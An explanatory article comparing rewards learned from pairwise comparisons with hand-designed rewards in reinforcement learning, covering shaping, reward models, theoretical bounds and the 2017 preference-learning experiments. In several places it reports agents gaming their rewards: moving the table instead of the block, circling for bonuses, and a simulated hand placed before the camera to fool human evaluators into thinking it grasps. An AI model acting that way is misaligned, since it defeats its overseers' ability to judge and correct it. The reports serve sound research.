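# Learning rewards from pairwise comparisons versus designing them by hand: sample efficiency, online and offline feedback, and synthetic oracles

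## Rewards written by hand and rewards learned from comparisons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Usually a person writes the reward as a formula or a short program, called a hand-designed reward. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a judge instead picks the better of two pieces of the agent's behaviour, and the agent learns from many such choices. Researchers developed the method on simulated robots and video games, and it later became a common stage in training language models. How well it compares with a hand-designed reward depends partly on which resources one counts and on who or what does the judging.

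### A robot that pushes a block

In the Farama Foundation's *Push*, a standard simulated practice task, a robot arm with seven joints has to push a block across a table to a target position with its gripper locked shut. Twenty-five times a second, the agent receives an observation, which consists of 25 numbers describing the gripper and the block, plus the target's position. It responds with an action, which is a small displacement of the gripper. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. It is now generally a neural network, and training adjusts it.

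After each action, the environment returns a single number, the reward. One attempt, or episode, lasts 50 steps (two seconds), and the sum of its rewards is the return. Many algorithms also discount later rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

### Sparse, dense and shaped rewards

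Push has two available rewards. The sparse reward is −1 for each step that leaves the block 5 cm or more from the target, and 0 otherwise. An episode's return is −30 if the block arrives after 30 steps and stays there, and −50 if it never arrives. The dense reward is minus the distance in metres between the block and the target, so it changes a little whenever the block moves.

The sparse reward defines the goal clearly but gives little help at the start of training. An untrained policy moves the gripper mostly at random. If the block never reaches the target, every episode has the same return, so the returns don't distinguish good attempts from bad ones. The dense reward depends on the position of the block but not the gripper, so it is also flat until the gripper hits the block. After that, a nudge in the right direction raises the return. A designer who noticed this would probably add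 a term for the distance between gripper and block. Using intermediate rewards like this to guide learning towards the goal is called reward shaping.

Some tasks need a lot of reward design. Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another. With a reward of 1 for the finished stack and 0 otherwise, the agent made no progress on the full task. With an extra 0.25 for lifting the brick 3 cm off the table, it learned to grasp, but very slowly. A further 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the brick helped it learn to grasp faster, but it still did not stack. It solved the task only after the researchers added terms that rose smoothly as the fingers approached the brick and as the held brick approached its place on the other one. They warn that finding such a reward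 can take a lot of effort and experimentation. The reward may also require measurements that a real robot lacks, such as the exact position of each brick.

Other roboticists have still preferred sparse rewards. When OpenAI introduced Push and its related tasks in *Ingredients for robotics research*, it made sparse rewards the default, arguing that they are more realistic in robotics. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies an even simpler scheme, in which the agent receives a constant negative reward until it reaches the goal and the episode ends. Policies trained this way could beat policies trained on a dense reward, even when both were scored by that dense reward. On four real robots, they learned to work from camera images within two to three hours.

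The two sets of results are compatible. In the 2024 experiments, success depended on how often the untrained policy reached the goal, and an untrained arm almost never stacks a Lego brick by accident. Popov and colleagues did eventually solve stacking with the sparse reward, by starting episodes at points along a successful run. The design work then goes into the starting positions instead of the reward, and someone still has to supply the successful run.

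### How hand-designed rewards go wrong

An agent maximises the reward formula it is given, even when that formula differs from what the designer intended. Reward hacking means obtaining high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. Sparse rewards are vulnerable to this. Boing Boing, reporting on a list of such cases by the researcher Victoria Krakovna, describes a robotic arm that was trained to slide a block to a target position on a table but moved the table instead. A reward that depends only on the block's position relative to the target is the same whether the arm pushes the block or moves the table.

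Failures of dense rewards can be harder to notice. For example, two episodes of Push might both begin with the block 20 cm from the target. In one, the arm spends 30 steps lining up and then puts the block exactly on the target, for a dense return of −6 and a sparse return of −30. In the other, the block reaches a point 6 cm from the target after five steps and stays there, for a dense return of −3.7 and a sparse return of −50. The dense reward therefore ranks the failure above the success. A perfect policy would do well under both rewards, but an agent that has not found one could learn to leave the block short of the target.

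Shaping adds its own failures. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) describe an agent in a boat-racing game that received a bonus for hitting green blocks along the course. It went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, and did not finish the race. In the Lego experiments, one agent held on to its brick because stacking would have interrupted the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. Another flipped the brick over instead of lifting it because the researchers had measured the brick's height from the wrong point.

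One way of shaping avoids part of the problem. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known shaping bugs to bonuses that lack a particular form. The safe form starts from a potential Φ, which can be any function that assigns a number to each state of the environment. On a step from state *s* to state *s′* the agent receives the extra reward

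F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In Push, Φ could be minus the distance from gripper to block. With γ = 1, moving 2 cm closer adds 0.02 to the reward and moving 2 cm away subtracts 0.02, so a round trip adds nothing. A bonus for approaching with no penalty for retreating would reward the gripper for moving back and forth. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides, describes a robot footballer that receives a bonus for getting the ball, so it vibrates against the ball and never tries to score.

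Adding F lowers the long-run value of every action in state *s* by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other added bonus may change which policy is optimal. The guarantee covers only the shaping term, so if the underlying reward function rewards moving the table, it still will after shaping. Parr points out that a badly chosen potential can also slow learning.

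Practitioners have followed the theorem less closely than one might expect. According to Parr's slides, everybody changed how they do shaping after the paper. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, states that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics relied on simpler, direct shaping without the guarantee. The humanoid study is probably the better guide for robotics because it cites particular systems.

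### Learning the reward from comparisons

The alternative is to learn the reward from comparisons instead of writing a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a procedure that much later work builds on. For the block-pushing arm, it works as follows.

1. The agent acts. Its policy, random at first, moves the arm about while the program records what happens.
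2. The program cuts short segments out of the recordings and shows the judge two of them as clips, each one to two seconds long. The judge picks the better clip, calls the two equal, or declares them impossible to compare, in which case the program drops the pair.
3. The program fits a reward model to all the labels collected so far. The model is a neural network that takes an observation and an action and outputs a number.
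4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy, with the model's output as the reward. The changed policy produces new behaviour, from which the program draws new pairs.

In practice the steps run side by side rather than in strict turn. At no point does the judge have to supply a number.

Getting from choices to numbers requires an assumption about how judges choose, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write R₁ for the sum of the model's rewards over the first segment and R₂ for the sum over the second. The assumed probability that the judge prefers the first is

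P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

Only the difference between the totals matters, as with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

Fitting the model means choosing its parameters so that the labels the judge actually gave come out as probable. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

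loss = −[μ₁ log P(1 over 2) + μ₂ log P(2 over 1)],

where μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0 if the judge chose the first segment, the reverse if the judge chose the second, and both are ½ for a tie. The program adds this up over all pairs and lowers the sum.

Suppose the model currently gives two segments totals of 3 and 2. The predicted probability that the judge prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. If the judge chooses the first, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the judge chooses the second, the loss is 1.31. The gradient of the loss with respect to each total has a magnitude of one minus the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. This is 0.27 if the judge chooses the first and 0.73 if the judge chooses the second, so less expected labels change the model more.

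A label applies to a whole segment and doesn't show which moment made the segment better. The model has to infer that from many overlapping comparisons. If segments with the block close to the target keep winning, whatever else happens in them, the best-fitting model assigns high reward when the block is close.

To improve this basic scheme, Christiano and colleagues fitted several reward models and averaged their normalised outputs. They also assumed a 10% chance that the judge answers at random, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. The predicted probability then never exceeds 0.95, so a single mistaken label adds at most about 3.0 to the loss, however far apart the two totals are.

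### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons of equal-length segments cannot determine the reward completely. Adding a constant *c* to the reward on every step adds *kc* to the total of each *k*-step segment, so the difference R₁ − R₂ stays the same. In the worked example, if both segments are 25 steps long, adding 0.04 to every step raises the totals to 4 and 3, and the probability is still 0.73. If the segments had different lengths, their totals would gain different amounts, and the constant would change the difference.

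In Push the constant does no harm, because every episode lasts 50 steps and every return shifts by the same amount. It can do a lot of harm where the agent's behaviour decides when an episode ends. Under the scheme that gives a reward of −1 per step until the robot reaches its goal, the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to every step changes the reward to +1, and the best policy is then to stay away from the goal. A judge who answered strictly from the original reward would call every pair of equal-length segments a tie, so no number of such labels would distinguish −1 from +1. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to an average of zero. They also removed variable-length episodes, because the way an episode ends can reveal information about the task.

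The undetermined constant is one example of a broader ambiguity, since several different rewards will generally fit the same data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out which transformations of a reward leave the optimal policies unchanged. The ambiguity matters for training if the rewards that fit the labels have different optimal policies.

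Learned rewards can be hacked too. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand between the object and the camera, which made the human evaluators think it was grasping the object. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. Krakovna and colleagues identify a second problem, that a reward model may generalise poorly from the clips it was fitted to, and note that additional feedback can correct an agent's attempts to exploit such errors. With a hand-designed reward, the designer has to find the mistake and rewrite the reward.

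### Three costs behind "sample efficiency"

Papers in this field often call a method sample-efficient, and the phrase can refer to three different costs.

Environment steps are the actions the agent takes while it learns, and environment efficiency means needing few of them. Steps are easier to collect in a simulator than on a real arm. Popov and colleagues count environment steps when they report a robust stacking policy within a million steps, which is under an hour on 16 simulated robots.

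A learning method is feedback-efficient if it needs few labels from the judge, which here are comparisons. A hand-designed reward needs no comparisons and scores every step without a judge. Christiano and colleagues obtained feedback on less than 1% of their agent's interactions with the environment, so the reward model had to score the rest.

Human time is the third cost. Their contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average, or 30 minutes to five hours per experiment. For a video game with 5,000 labels, the researchers estimated that labour cost about $36 at the 2017 US minimum wage and computing cost about $25. On those figures, cutting the number of labels much further would save little money.

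The human time a method needs is not proportional to the number of comparisons it uses. Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole trajectories, while Christiano and colleagues used clips of a second or two. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons but needed less than ten times as much human time. They also found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less so per frame. A method that halves the number of comparisons by showing longer clips may therefore save the judge no time.

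Human time should also include the time spent designing the reward, which is the part most easily left out. Writing a dense reward for Push takes minutes. Writing one for Lego stacking meant choosing its components, training agents, watching one of them flip the brick, and trying again. Preference learning also takes design work, since someone must write the judges' instructions and choose the clip length. But an experiment that compares 700 labels with a finished hand-designed reward counts the labeling time and omits the time spent designing that reward.

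### Two meanings of "offline"

The word "offline" causes similar confusion, because researchers apply it both to the feedback and to the agent's access to the environment. Offline feedback consists of comparisons collected once, before the agent trains, while online feedback is collected during training, on the current agent's behaviour. Either kind can be used whether the agent is free to act in the environment or has to learn from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour.

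| | The agent may act in the environment | The agent has only a fixed dataset |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels collected before training** | A test by Christiano and colleagues that gathered all comparisons at the beginning and then let the agent train in the simulator | A laboratory holds a log of robot pushes and a file of judged pairs from it, and trains a policy with the robot switched off |
| **Labels collected during training** | The main procedure of Christiano and colleagues, with new pairs drawn from the agent's latest behaviour | The laboratory uses the same log, but keeps sending recorded clips to the judge as the reward model changes |

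In the bottom right-hand cell, the judge gives new labels to old behaviour and so never sees what the present policy would do. More labels can improve the reward model on pushes in the log, but they cannot add pushes that nobody recorded. This is a problem of coverage, which is how far the data contain the behaviours that a good policy would produce.

In the top left-hand cell, the agent can reach new situations, but the reward model has labels only for clips of an untrained arm. If the block rarely came near the target in those clips, the model has little basis for scoring the last few centimetres of a push, which decide whether the task succeeds.

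### Programs that stand in for the judge

Most experiments on these questions replace the human judge with a synthetic oracle, a program that normally compares two segments by adding up the benchmark's built-in reward over each and choosing the one with the higher total. Researchers withhold this reward from the preference learner and use it afterwards to score the result.

A synthetic oracle answers at once and costs almost nothing, so researchers can repeat an experiment many times and vary one thing at a time. Christiano and colleagues averaged five runs for each simulated robot task with their oracle, but had only one run per task with human feedback. If an agent does badly even though the oracle labeled every comparison correctly, researchers can also rule out mistaken labels as the cause.

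An oracle's answers still depend on the reward it uses. Suppose an oracle for Push uses the sparse reward, and two one-second clips both show the block far from the target. The reward totals −25 for each clip, so the oracle reports a tie, even if the arm in one clip is pushing the block toward the target. An oracle that uses the dense reward would pick that clip. A person would probably pick it too, but people also make mistakes, get tired and disagree with one another. Some researchers therefore use simulated teachers, which are oracles built to err in specified ways.

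## What mathematical results say about the cost of comparisons

A comparison of two trajectories (complete records of an episode) gives less information than their rewards, because it shows only which has the higher reward. An agent might therefore need more experience or more feedback to learn from comparisons. Theorists have proved bounds on how much of each an algorithm needs in the worst case. Under certain assumptions, an agent that can act in its environment needs no extra environment steps to learn from comparisons, though it still needs comparison labels. With a fixed dataset, learning from comparisons can require much better data than learning from rewards.

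### Turning comparisons back into rewards

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, place a program called a preference-to-reward interface between the judge and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which here means learning from comparisons.) The algorithm requests rewards as usual, and the interface supplies them.

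1. Before training, the program runs a random policy once and stores the result as a reference trajectory, τ₀. It also starts with a set of candidate reward functions.
2. The algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ. If the program has answered for τ before, it returns the same number.
3. Otherwise it checks how far the candidates disagree about the difference r(τ) − r(τ₀). If they agree to within a set tolerance, it returns the difference that any one of them gives, without consulting the judge.
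4. If they disagree, it asks the judge to compare τ with τ₀ many times, converts the share of wins into a reward difference, and returns that. It then drops the candidates that fit the judge's answers badly.

The conversion in step 4 uses the link function, which maps the difference in reward between two trajectories to the probability that the judge prefers the first. In the Bradley–Terry model this function is the logistic curve, so if the judge prefers τ to τ₀ 73% of the time, their rewards differ by about 1. The algorithm receives every reward relative to that of τ₀, which shifts all rewards by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.

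With high probability, the algorithm gets within ε of the best achievable return. It needs as many environment steps as it would with the true rewards, plus a number of comparisons of order

d² / (α² g(ε)²),

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here *d* is the eluder dimension, a measure of how varied the candidate reward functions are. It is roughly the length of the longest series of trajectories in which each reward could still surprise someone who knew the earlier ones. For a reward that is a weighted sum of *k* features, it is about *k*. The term g(ε) is the error in the rewards that the algorithm can tolerate, and α is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible reward differences.

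This expression does not include the length of training. Once the candidates agree, the algorithm can keep training without new labels. If it queried the judge about every trajectory, the number of labels would grow with training. Learning the whole reward function first would avoid that, but Wang and colleagues point out that without a good existing dataset, collecting the trajectories needed to learn it is at least as hard as reinforcement learning.

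The theorem shows how to save environment steps, but it does not guarantee that few labels will be enough. For an environment with *S* states, *A* actions and episodes of *H* steps, one version of the method needs about H³SA/ε² episodes and H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons of single steps. With 100 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, the second expression is 640 times the first if α is ¼, the logistic curve's steepest slope, and the ratio is larger if α is smaller. Both expressions are upper limits that leave out constants, so the ratio does not predict how many comparisons per episode the method would need in practice.

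The slope matters because near-certain answers give little information about the size of a difference. If two trajectories are equally good, about 400 independent answers are enough to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.1. If the true difference is 5, the judge picks the better one 99.3% of the time, and the same precision requires about 15,000 answers. Longer episodes allow larger differences, so α can shrink exponentially with episode length. Wang and colleagues list this as an open problem and conjecture that a local measure of the slope could replace α.

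### What no number of comparisons can settle

The theorem requires that the judge's preferences come from a reward function, that the candidate set contains this function, and that the program is given the link function. The link function's slope must also be at least α everywhere. Wang and colleagues give two small examples of what happens when a condition on the link function fails.

In one example, a judge who never makes a mistake always prefers the first of three outcomes to the second and the second to the third. Action *a* leads to the first or third outcome with equal probability, while action *b* always leads to the second. The judge's answers fit rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1, which give *a* an average reward of −0.25, but they also fit rewards of 1, 0 and −0.5, which give *a* an average of +0.25. Action *b* is worth 0 in both cases, so more comparisons of these outcomes would not show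 which action is better.

A judge who sometimes errs would be more useful here, because the frequency of errors shows how close two outcomes are. The usual synthetic oracle never errs, since it always picks the segment with the higher total reward. Even so, comparing many different segments may determine the reward more precisely than comparing three outcomes. The difficulty also depends on randomness in the environment. If each action always led to the same outcome, ranking the outcomes would be enough to choose the best action.

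In the other example, the judge does err, but the program doesn't know the link function. The judge prefers the first outcome to the second 70% of the time, the second to the third 80%, and the first to the third 90.3%. The logistic curve gives rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. A different curve, which rises in a straight line and then flattens, fits the same percentages with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Suppose action *a* leads to the first outcome with probability 0.61 and to the third with probability 0.39, and *b* again leads to the second. Then *b* is slightly better under the logistic curve and *a* is slightly better under the other. (Wang and colleagues print the two probabilities the other way round, which would make *b* better under both.)

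Human preferences may not come from a reward function. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by the psychologist Amos Tversky in which people's preferences were intransitive, so that someone might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward function can reproduce such a cycle, and there may be no best policy in the usual sense. Wang and colleagues instead look for a von Neumann winner, a randomised policy that wins at least half of its comparisons on average against any other policy. To find one, they train two copies of the agent against each other and use the judge's choice between their trajectories as the score.

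### Regret bounds for online feedback

Other results bound the regret, the total amount by which the policies used during training fall short of the best policy. If regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the average shortfall per round halves when the number of rounds quadruples.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, analyse an optimistic planning algorithm. It keeps a set of plausible models of the environment and another of the judge's preferences. In each episode it discards every policy that some other policy would clearly beat. From the rest it runs the two policies whose comparison is most uncertain, and the judge compares the results. When both kinds of model are linear, the bound is

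Regret(K) ≤ Õ( d_P √(HK) + d_T √K ).

Here *K* is the number of episodes, *H* is the number of steps in each, d_P is the number of features that describe how the environment responds to actions, and d_T is the number that describe the judge's preferences. Õ omits constants and logarithmic factors. Chen and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has a regret of order d_P√K + d_T√K on some problem, so the Õ bound can be improved by at most a factor of √H and logarithmic factors.

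The paper measures the shortfall by how far the best policy's chance of winning a comparison exceeds one half. This measure requires a policy to exist that no other policy beats on average, but it doesn't require a reward behind the preferences. The paper describes its algorithm as computationally inefficient.

Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the expensive search by exploring at random. They assume the Bradley–Terry model and a reward that is a weighted sum of *d* known features. In each round, the program fits the weights to the labels and adds random noise to them, with more noise where the labels leave the weights uncertain. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the noisy reward. The judge compares one trajectory from this policy with one from the previous policy. Now and then the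 noise makes a neglected behaviour look attractive, and the agent tries it. The bound is

Regret(T) ≤ O( √( κ d³ T log(dT/δ)³ ) ),

where *T* is the number of rounds and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The factor κ is one divided by the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the possible reward differences, so it plays the role of 1/α. Chen and colleagues count regret in winning probability and Schlaginhaufen and colleagues count it in reward, so the two bounds cannot be ranked directly. The 2025 bound also leaves out the environment steps spent on training a policy within each round.

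A second version, which only explores, finds a policy within ε of the best after about κd³/ε² rounds. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues give a corresponding bound of κ²d³/ε² comparisons for the preference-to-reward interface. If reward differences can reach 5, κ is about 150, so the extra factor of κ makes their bound much larger.

Both versions need a label in every round, which is impractical with a human judge. A third version collects a batch of trajectory pairs, then uses experimental design to choose which to label, favouring pairs whose features differ in ways that earlier pairs did not cover. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of *T*, several people can label a batch at the same time, and the regret bound rises by only a constant factor. But the worst-case number of labels doesn't fall. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Sekhari and colleagues that some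 problems need on the order of *T* labels to keep regret near √T.

The paper's own experiment had better results than this worst case. The task was a simple one, balancing a pole on a simulated cart, and a program generated the preferences from the task's own reward. Over ten runs, all three methods tested did about as well as standard reinforcement learning on that reward. The method with experimental design performed best and used far fewer labels than the others. Because the labels and the benchmark used the same reward, the experiment shows that comparisons can recover a good reward that already exists.

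### When the data rarely include an action

Online feedback lets an agent correct some of its mistakes. If the reward model overrates a behaviour, the agent tries it and the judge marks it down. This correction doesn't happen when all the labels are collected beforehand.

The usual cross-entropy fit produces the maximum-likelihood reward. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximises this reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average, for any number of comparisons above one.

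A three-action example shows how a reward that fits the data well can lead to a poor policy. Suppose the true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 0 and 0, and the dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of A with B but only four of C with B. If B's reward is set to zero, the maximum-likelihood estimate of each other action's reward is the logarithm of its ratio of wins to losses.

| Action | True reward | Wins against B | Estimate | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
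|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 731 of 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| B | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 3 of 4 | 1.10 | 2.50 | −1.40 |

C is no better than B, but it has a 31% chance of winning at least three of the four comparisons. If it does, its estimated reward exceeds A's, and a policy that maximizes estimated reward chooses C and loses 1 unit of reward. Another 10,000 comparisons of A with B would not help. Because the policy chooses the action with the highest estimate, it tends to choose actions whose reward the model overestimates.

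The remedy that Zhu and colleagues analyse is pessimism, which means scoring each policy by a low but plausible estimate of its reward. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, the score is

score(π) = θ̂ · (φ_π − v) − f ‖Σ^(−1/2) (φ_π − v)‖.

Here θ̂ is the vector of estimated weights, and φ_π is the average feature vector of the actions that policy π chooses. The matrix Σ summarises which feature differences the dataset contains, and *f* sets the size of the penalty. The penalty needs a reference vector *v* because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting *v* to the most common feature vector in the data.

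In the example, with B as the reference, the penalty is a constant divided by the square root of the number of comparisons with B. The table uses a constant of 5 for illustration, which gives A the highest score. If C had won all four comparisons, its maximum-likelihood estimate would be infinite, so the method also needs a limit on the estimates. With a limit of 3, C would score 0.5 and A would still have the highest score.

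For this pessimistic method, Zhu and colleagues prove that when the data determine all the weights, the shortfall is at most of order

(1/γ) √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) × ‖Σ^(−1/2) (φ* − v)‖,

where *n* is the number of comparisons, *d* the number of features, δ the probability of failure, and γ the slope of the logistic curve at the largest reward the model allows. The last factor measures coverage. It is large when the data say little about φ*, the features of the best policy's actions. A matching lower bound shows that no method can improve on the dependence on *n*, *d* and coverage by more than a constant factor.

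Pessimism can also lower the reward. If C's true reward were 2, the pessimistic policy in the example would still choose A and get 1 less reward than C would give. The guarantee is weak here because the data barely cover the best action. An online learner would instead collect more comparisons of C.

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches for the case where the dataset is fixed but a judge is still available. A model of the environment is learned from the dataset, and the judge compares trajectories simulated with that model. The method is optimistic in choosing which trajectories to compare and pessimistic about behaviour outside the data. The number of samples it needs still depends on how well the dataset covers the optimal policy.

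### Why labels on whole trajectories can need more coverage

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extend pessimism beyond weighted sums of features. Their algorithm keeps every reward function that explains the labels almost as well as the best-fitting one. It scores each policy by its advantage over a reference behaviour under the least favourable of these functions, and then picks the policy with the highest score. To come within ε of a chosen target policy, it needs a number of comparisons of order

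C_r² κ² log(𝒩/δ) / ε².

The symbol 𝒩 measures the size of the set of reward functions, κ again grows as the link function flattens, and δ is the probability of failure. C_r measures how badly the data cover the target policy. It compares the error a wrong reward function could make on that policy with its error on the recorded pairs.

In the worst case, C_r² is the largest ratio between a trajectory's probability under the target policy and its probability in the data. This can be much larger than the same ratio for single steps. Suppose a robot moves left or right at each of ten steps, the data contain moves chosen at random with equal probability, and the target policy always moves left. At each step, the probability of moving left is 1 under the target policy and 1/2 in the data, so the ratio is 2. The all-left trajectory has probability 1 under the target policy and 1/1,024 in the data,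 so its ratio is 1,024. In general, a ratio of *C* per step can become C^H over *H* steps.

Zhan and colleagues prove that assuming a trajectory's reward is the sum of its step rewards does not, in general, avoid this problem. Suppose half the recorded two-step trajectories go left then right, and the other half go right then left. The data contain both moves at both steps, so an agent that saw the step rewards would learn the value of every move. A judge who compares whole trajectories reveals only the difference between the two totals. If the totals are equal, moving left may be better than moving right by 1 at both steps, or worse by 1 at both steps. The best policy is to go left twice in the first case and right twice in the second, and more labels on these trajectories cannot distinguish the two cases. Zhan and colleagues believe theirs is the first proof that learning from fixed data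 is harder with comparisons than with step-level rewards.

Labels on single actions can narrow the gap. Zhan and colleagues prove a guarantee for such labels that needs coverage only of individual states and actions. They assume that near-ties between the best action and the others are rare, and that the judge compares actions by the total reward that would follow if the agent then acted perfectly. In the block-pushing task, a person judging one movement of the gripper would have to foresee the rest of the push.

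The algorithm for whole trajectories is also hard to use in practice, because finding the best policy under the least favourable reward is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest an approximation that replaces the restriction on reward functions with a penalty. Two years later, *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still described the theory of the offline setting as relatively limited and named achieving sufficient conservatism as a primary challenge.

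### What the bounds leave out

Zhu et al. and Schlaginhaufen et al. assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, whereas a neural network learns its features from the data. The results of Wang et al. and Zhan et al. allow more general reward functions, but the set of candidate functions must contain the true one, and the algorithms must search that set for disagreements or worst cases. Zhu et al. acknowledge that their pessimistic algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network. They suggest substitutes, such as keeping the trained policy close to the original one, which is common in language model training.

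Human error is another difficulty. The preference-to-reward interface may repeat the same comparison hundreds of times and treat the answers as independent, but a person who sees the same two clips again will probably repeat the first answer. Wang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about asking one person to rank many copies of the same two items. Repetition also can't correct a misperception that evaluators share. The evaluators misled by the robot hand in front of the camera would have given the same wrong answer each time, and more such labels would increase the program's confidence in the wrong reward.

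The bounds also don't account for the trial and error of designing a reward like the one for Lego stacking, or for the chance that the finished reward is still wrong. Wang and colleagues compare their method with an algorithm that receives the correct reward at every step. The bounds therefore can't show whether a given number of comparisons takes more or less work than writing the reward by hand.

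## Experiments that set learned rewards against a task's own reward

Another way to compare the two methods is to train one agent on the task's own reward (the reward function that comes with the benchmark) and another on comparisons, and see which does better. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017 on 15 standard tasks, and later studies copied much of their design. On simulated robots, 700 comparisons worked almost as well as the task's own reward. On video games, the results were mixed even with thousands of comparisons. In a 2025 re-test with simulated feedback, learned rewards matched the task's own reward in some environments and fell well short in others.

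### The 2017 experiment

Eight of the tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In five of them (Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Cheetah and Ant), a simulated body has to travel to the right. In Reacher, an arm has to keep its tip near a dot, and the other two MuJoCo tasks involve balancing a single and a double pendulum. The remaining seven tasks were the Atari games BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

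For these tasks the researchers trained agents on three sources of reward:

- the task's own reward, with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm
- a reward model fitted to labels from a synthetic oracle that consulted the task's own reward
- a reward model fitted to labels from people

They scored every agent by the task's own reward, including those that never received it. Their stated aim was to do nearly as well as ordinary training with much less feedback.

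Most of the judges were contractors who did not know the algorithm. They read a short guide to good and bad behaviour in each task and played each game for five minutes before judging it. One of the researchers judged Reacher and Cheetah to save time.

Clips lasted 1.5 seconds for the robots, which is 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and 1.7 seconds (25 steps) for the games. A quarter of the robot labels came from clips of an untrained policy. The rest were collected during training at a falling rate, which had halved by two million frames. To choose which pairs of clips to compare, the program fitted three reward models to different random samples of the labels. It then drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed the judge those on which the models' predictions differed most. The fit allowed for 10% random answers even when the judge was the oracle, whose answers contained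 no errors.

### How close the learned rewards came

On all eight robot tasks, agents trained on rewards learned from 700 labels nearly matched the average performance of agents trained on the task's own reward, but their training was less stable and varied more. With 1,400 oracle labels, they did slightly better than the agents trained on the task's own reward.

Human labels were usually slightly less effective than the oracle's. Depending on the task, they ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient, so at worst 700 human labels were about as useful as 350 oracle labels. Ant was an exception, where human labels were clearly better.

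The Atari results varied more. (The paper's text gives 350, 700 and 1,400 as the numbers of oracle labels for Atari too, but the results it goes on to describe use 3,300 and more.)

| Game | Oracle labels compared with training on the game's own reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Matched it or came close with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Came near it eventually, but learned more slowly |
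| Space Invaders, Breakout | Never matched it, though the agent improved a great deal |
| Enduro | Learned with difficulty, as did the agent trained on the game's own reward |

On most games, 5,500 human labels did about as well as 5,500 oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 oracle labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels were less effective because people made mistakes, contractors working on the same run judged differently, and they labeled at an uneven pace, which could concentrate the labels on a narrow part of the game. On Qbert, the agent with human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to follow. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a post about the same work, reports that the system failed completely in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout.

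In the driving game Enduro, by contrast, training on human labels beat training the baseline algorithm, A3C, on the game's own reward. An agent that steers at random seldom passes another car, so the game's reward gives it little to learn from, and the oracle's labels have the same weakness. People preferred clips in which the car made any progress towards passing. But the result was only comparable to what DQN, another reinforcement learning algorithm, achieves on the game's own reward, so the human labels made up for a weakness in A3C's exploration that a different algorithm could largely overcome without them.

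### Removing parts of the method

The researchers also tested the method with parts changed or removed, using 700 oracle labels per robot task and about 5,500 per game. Collecting all the labels at the start had the most striking effect. The reward model then captured only part of the task's own reward, and agents that maximised this part behaved oddly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. DeepMind attributes this behaviour to overestimated rewards in situations the labels did not cover.

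In another test, the oracle gave the exact total reward of each segment instead of comparing segments, and the program fitted the reward model to those totals. On the robot tasks, this worked much worse than comparisons, even though the totals contain more information. This is probably because the size of the rewards varies a lot, which makes the exact totals hard to predict. In the Atari experiments, the program clipped the rewards, so the model mostly had to predict their sign, and neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

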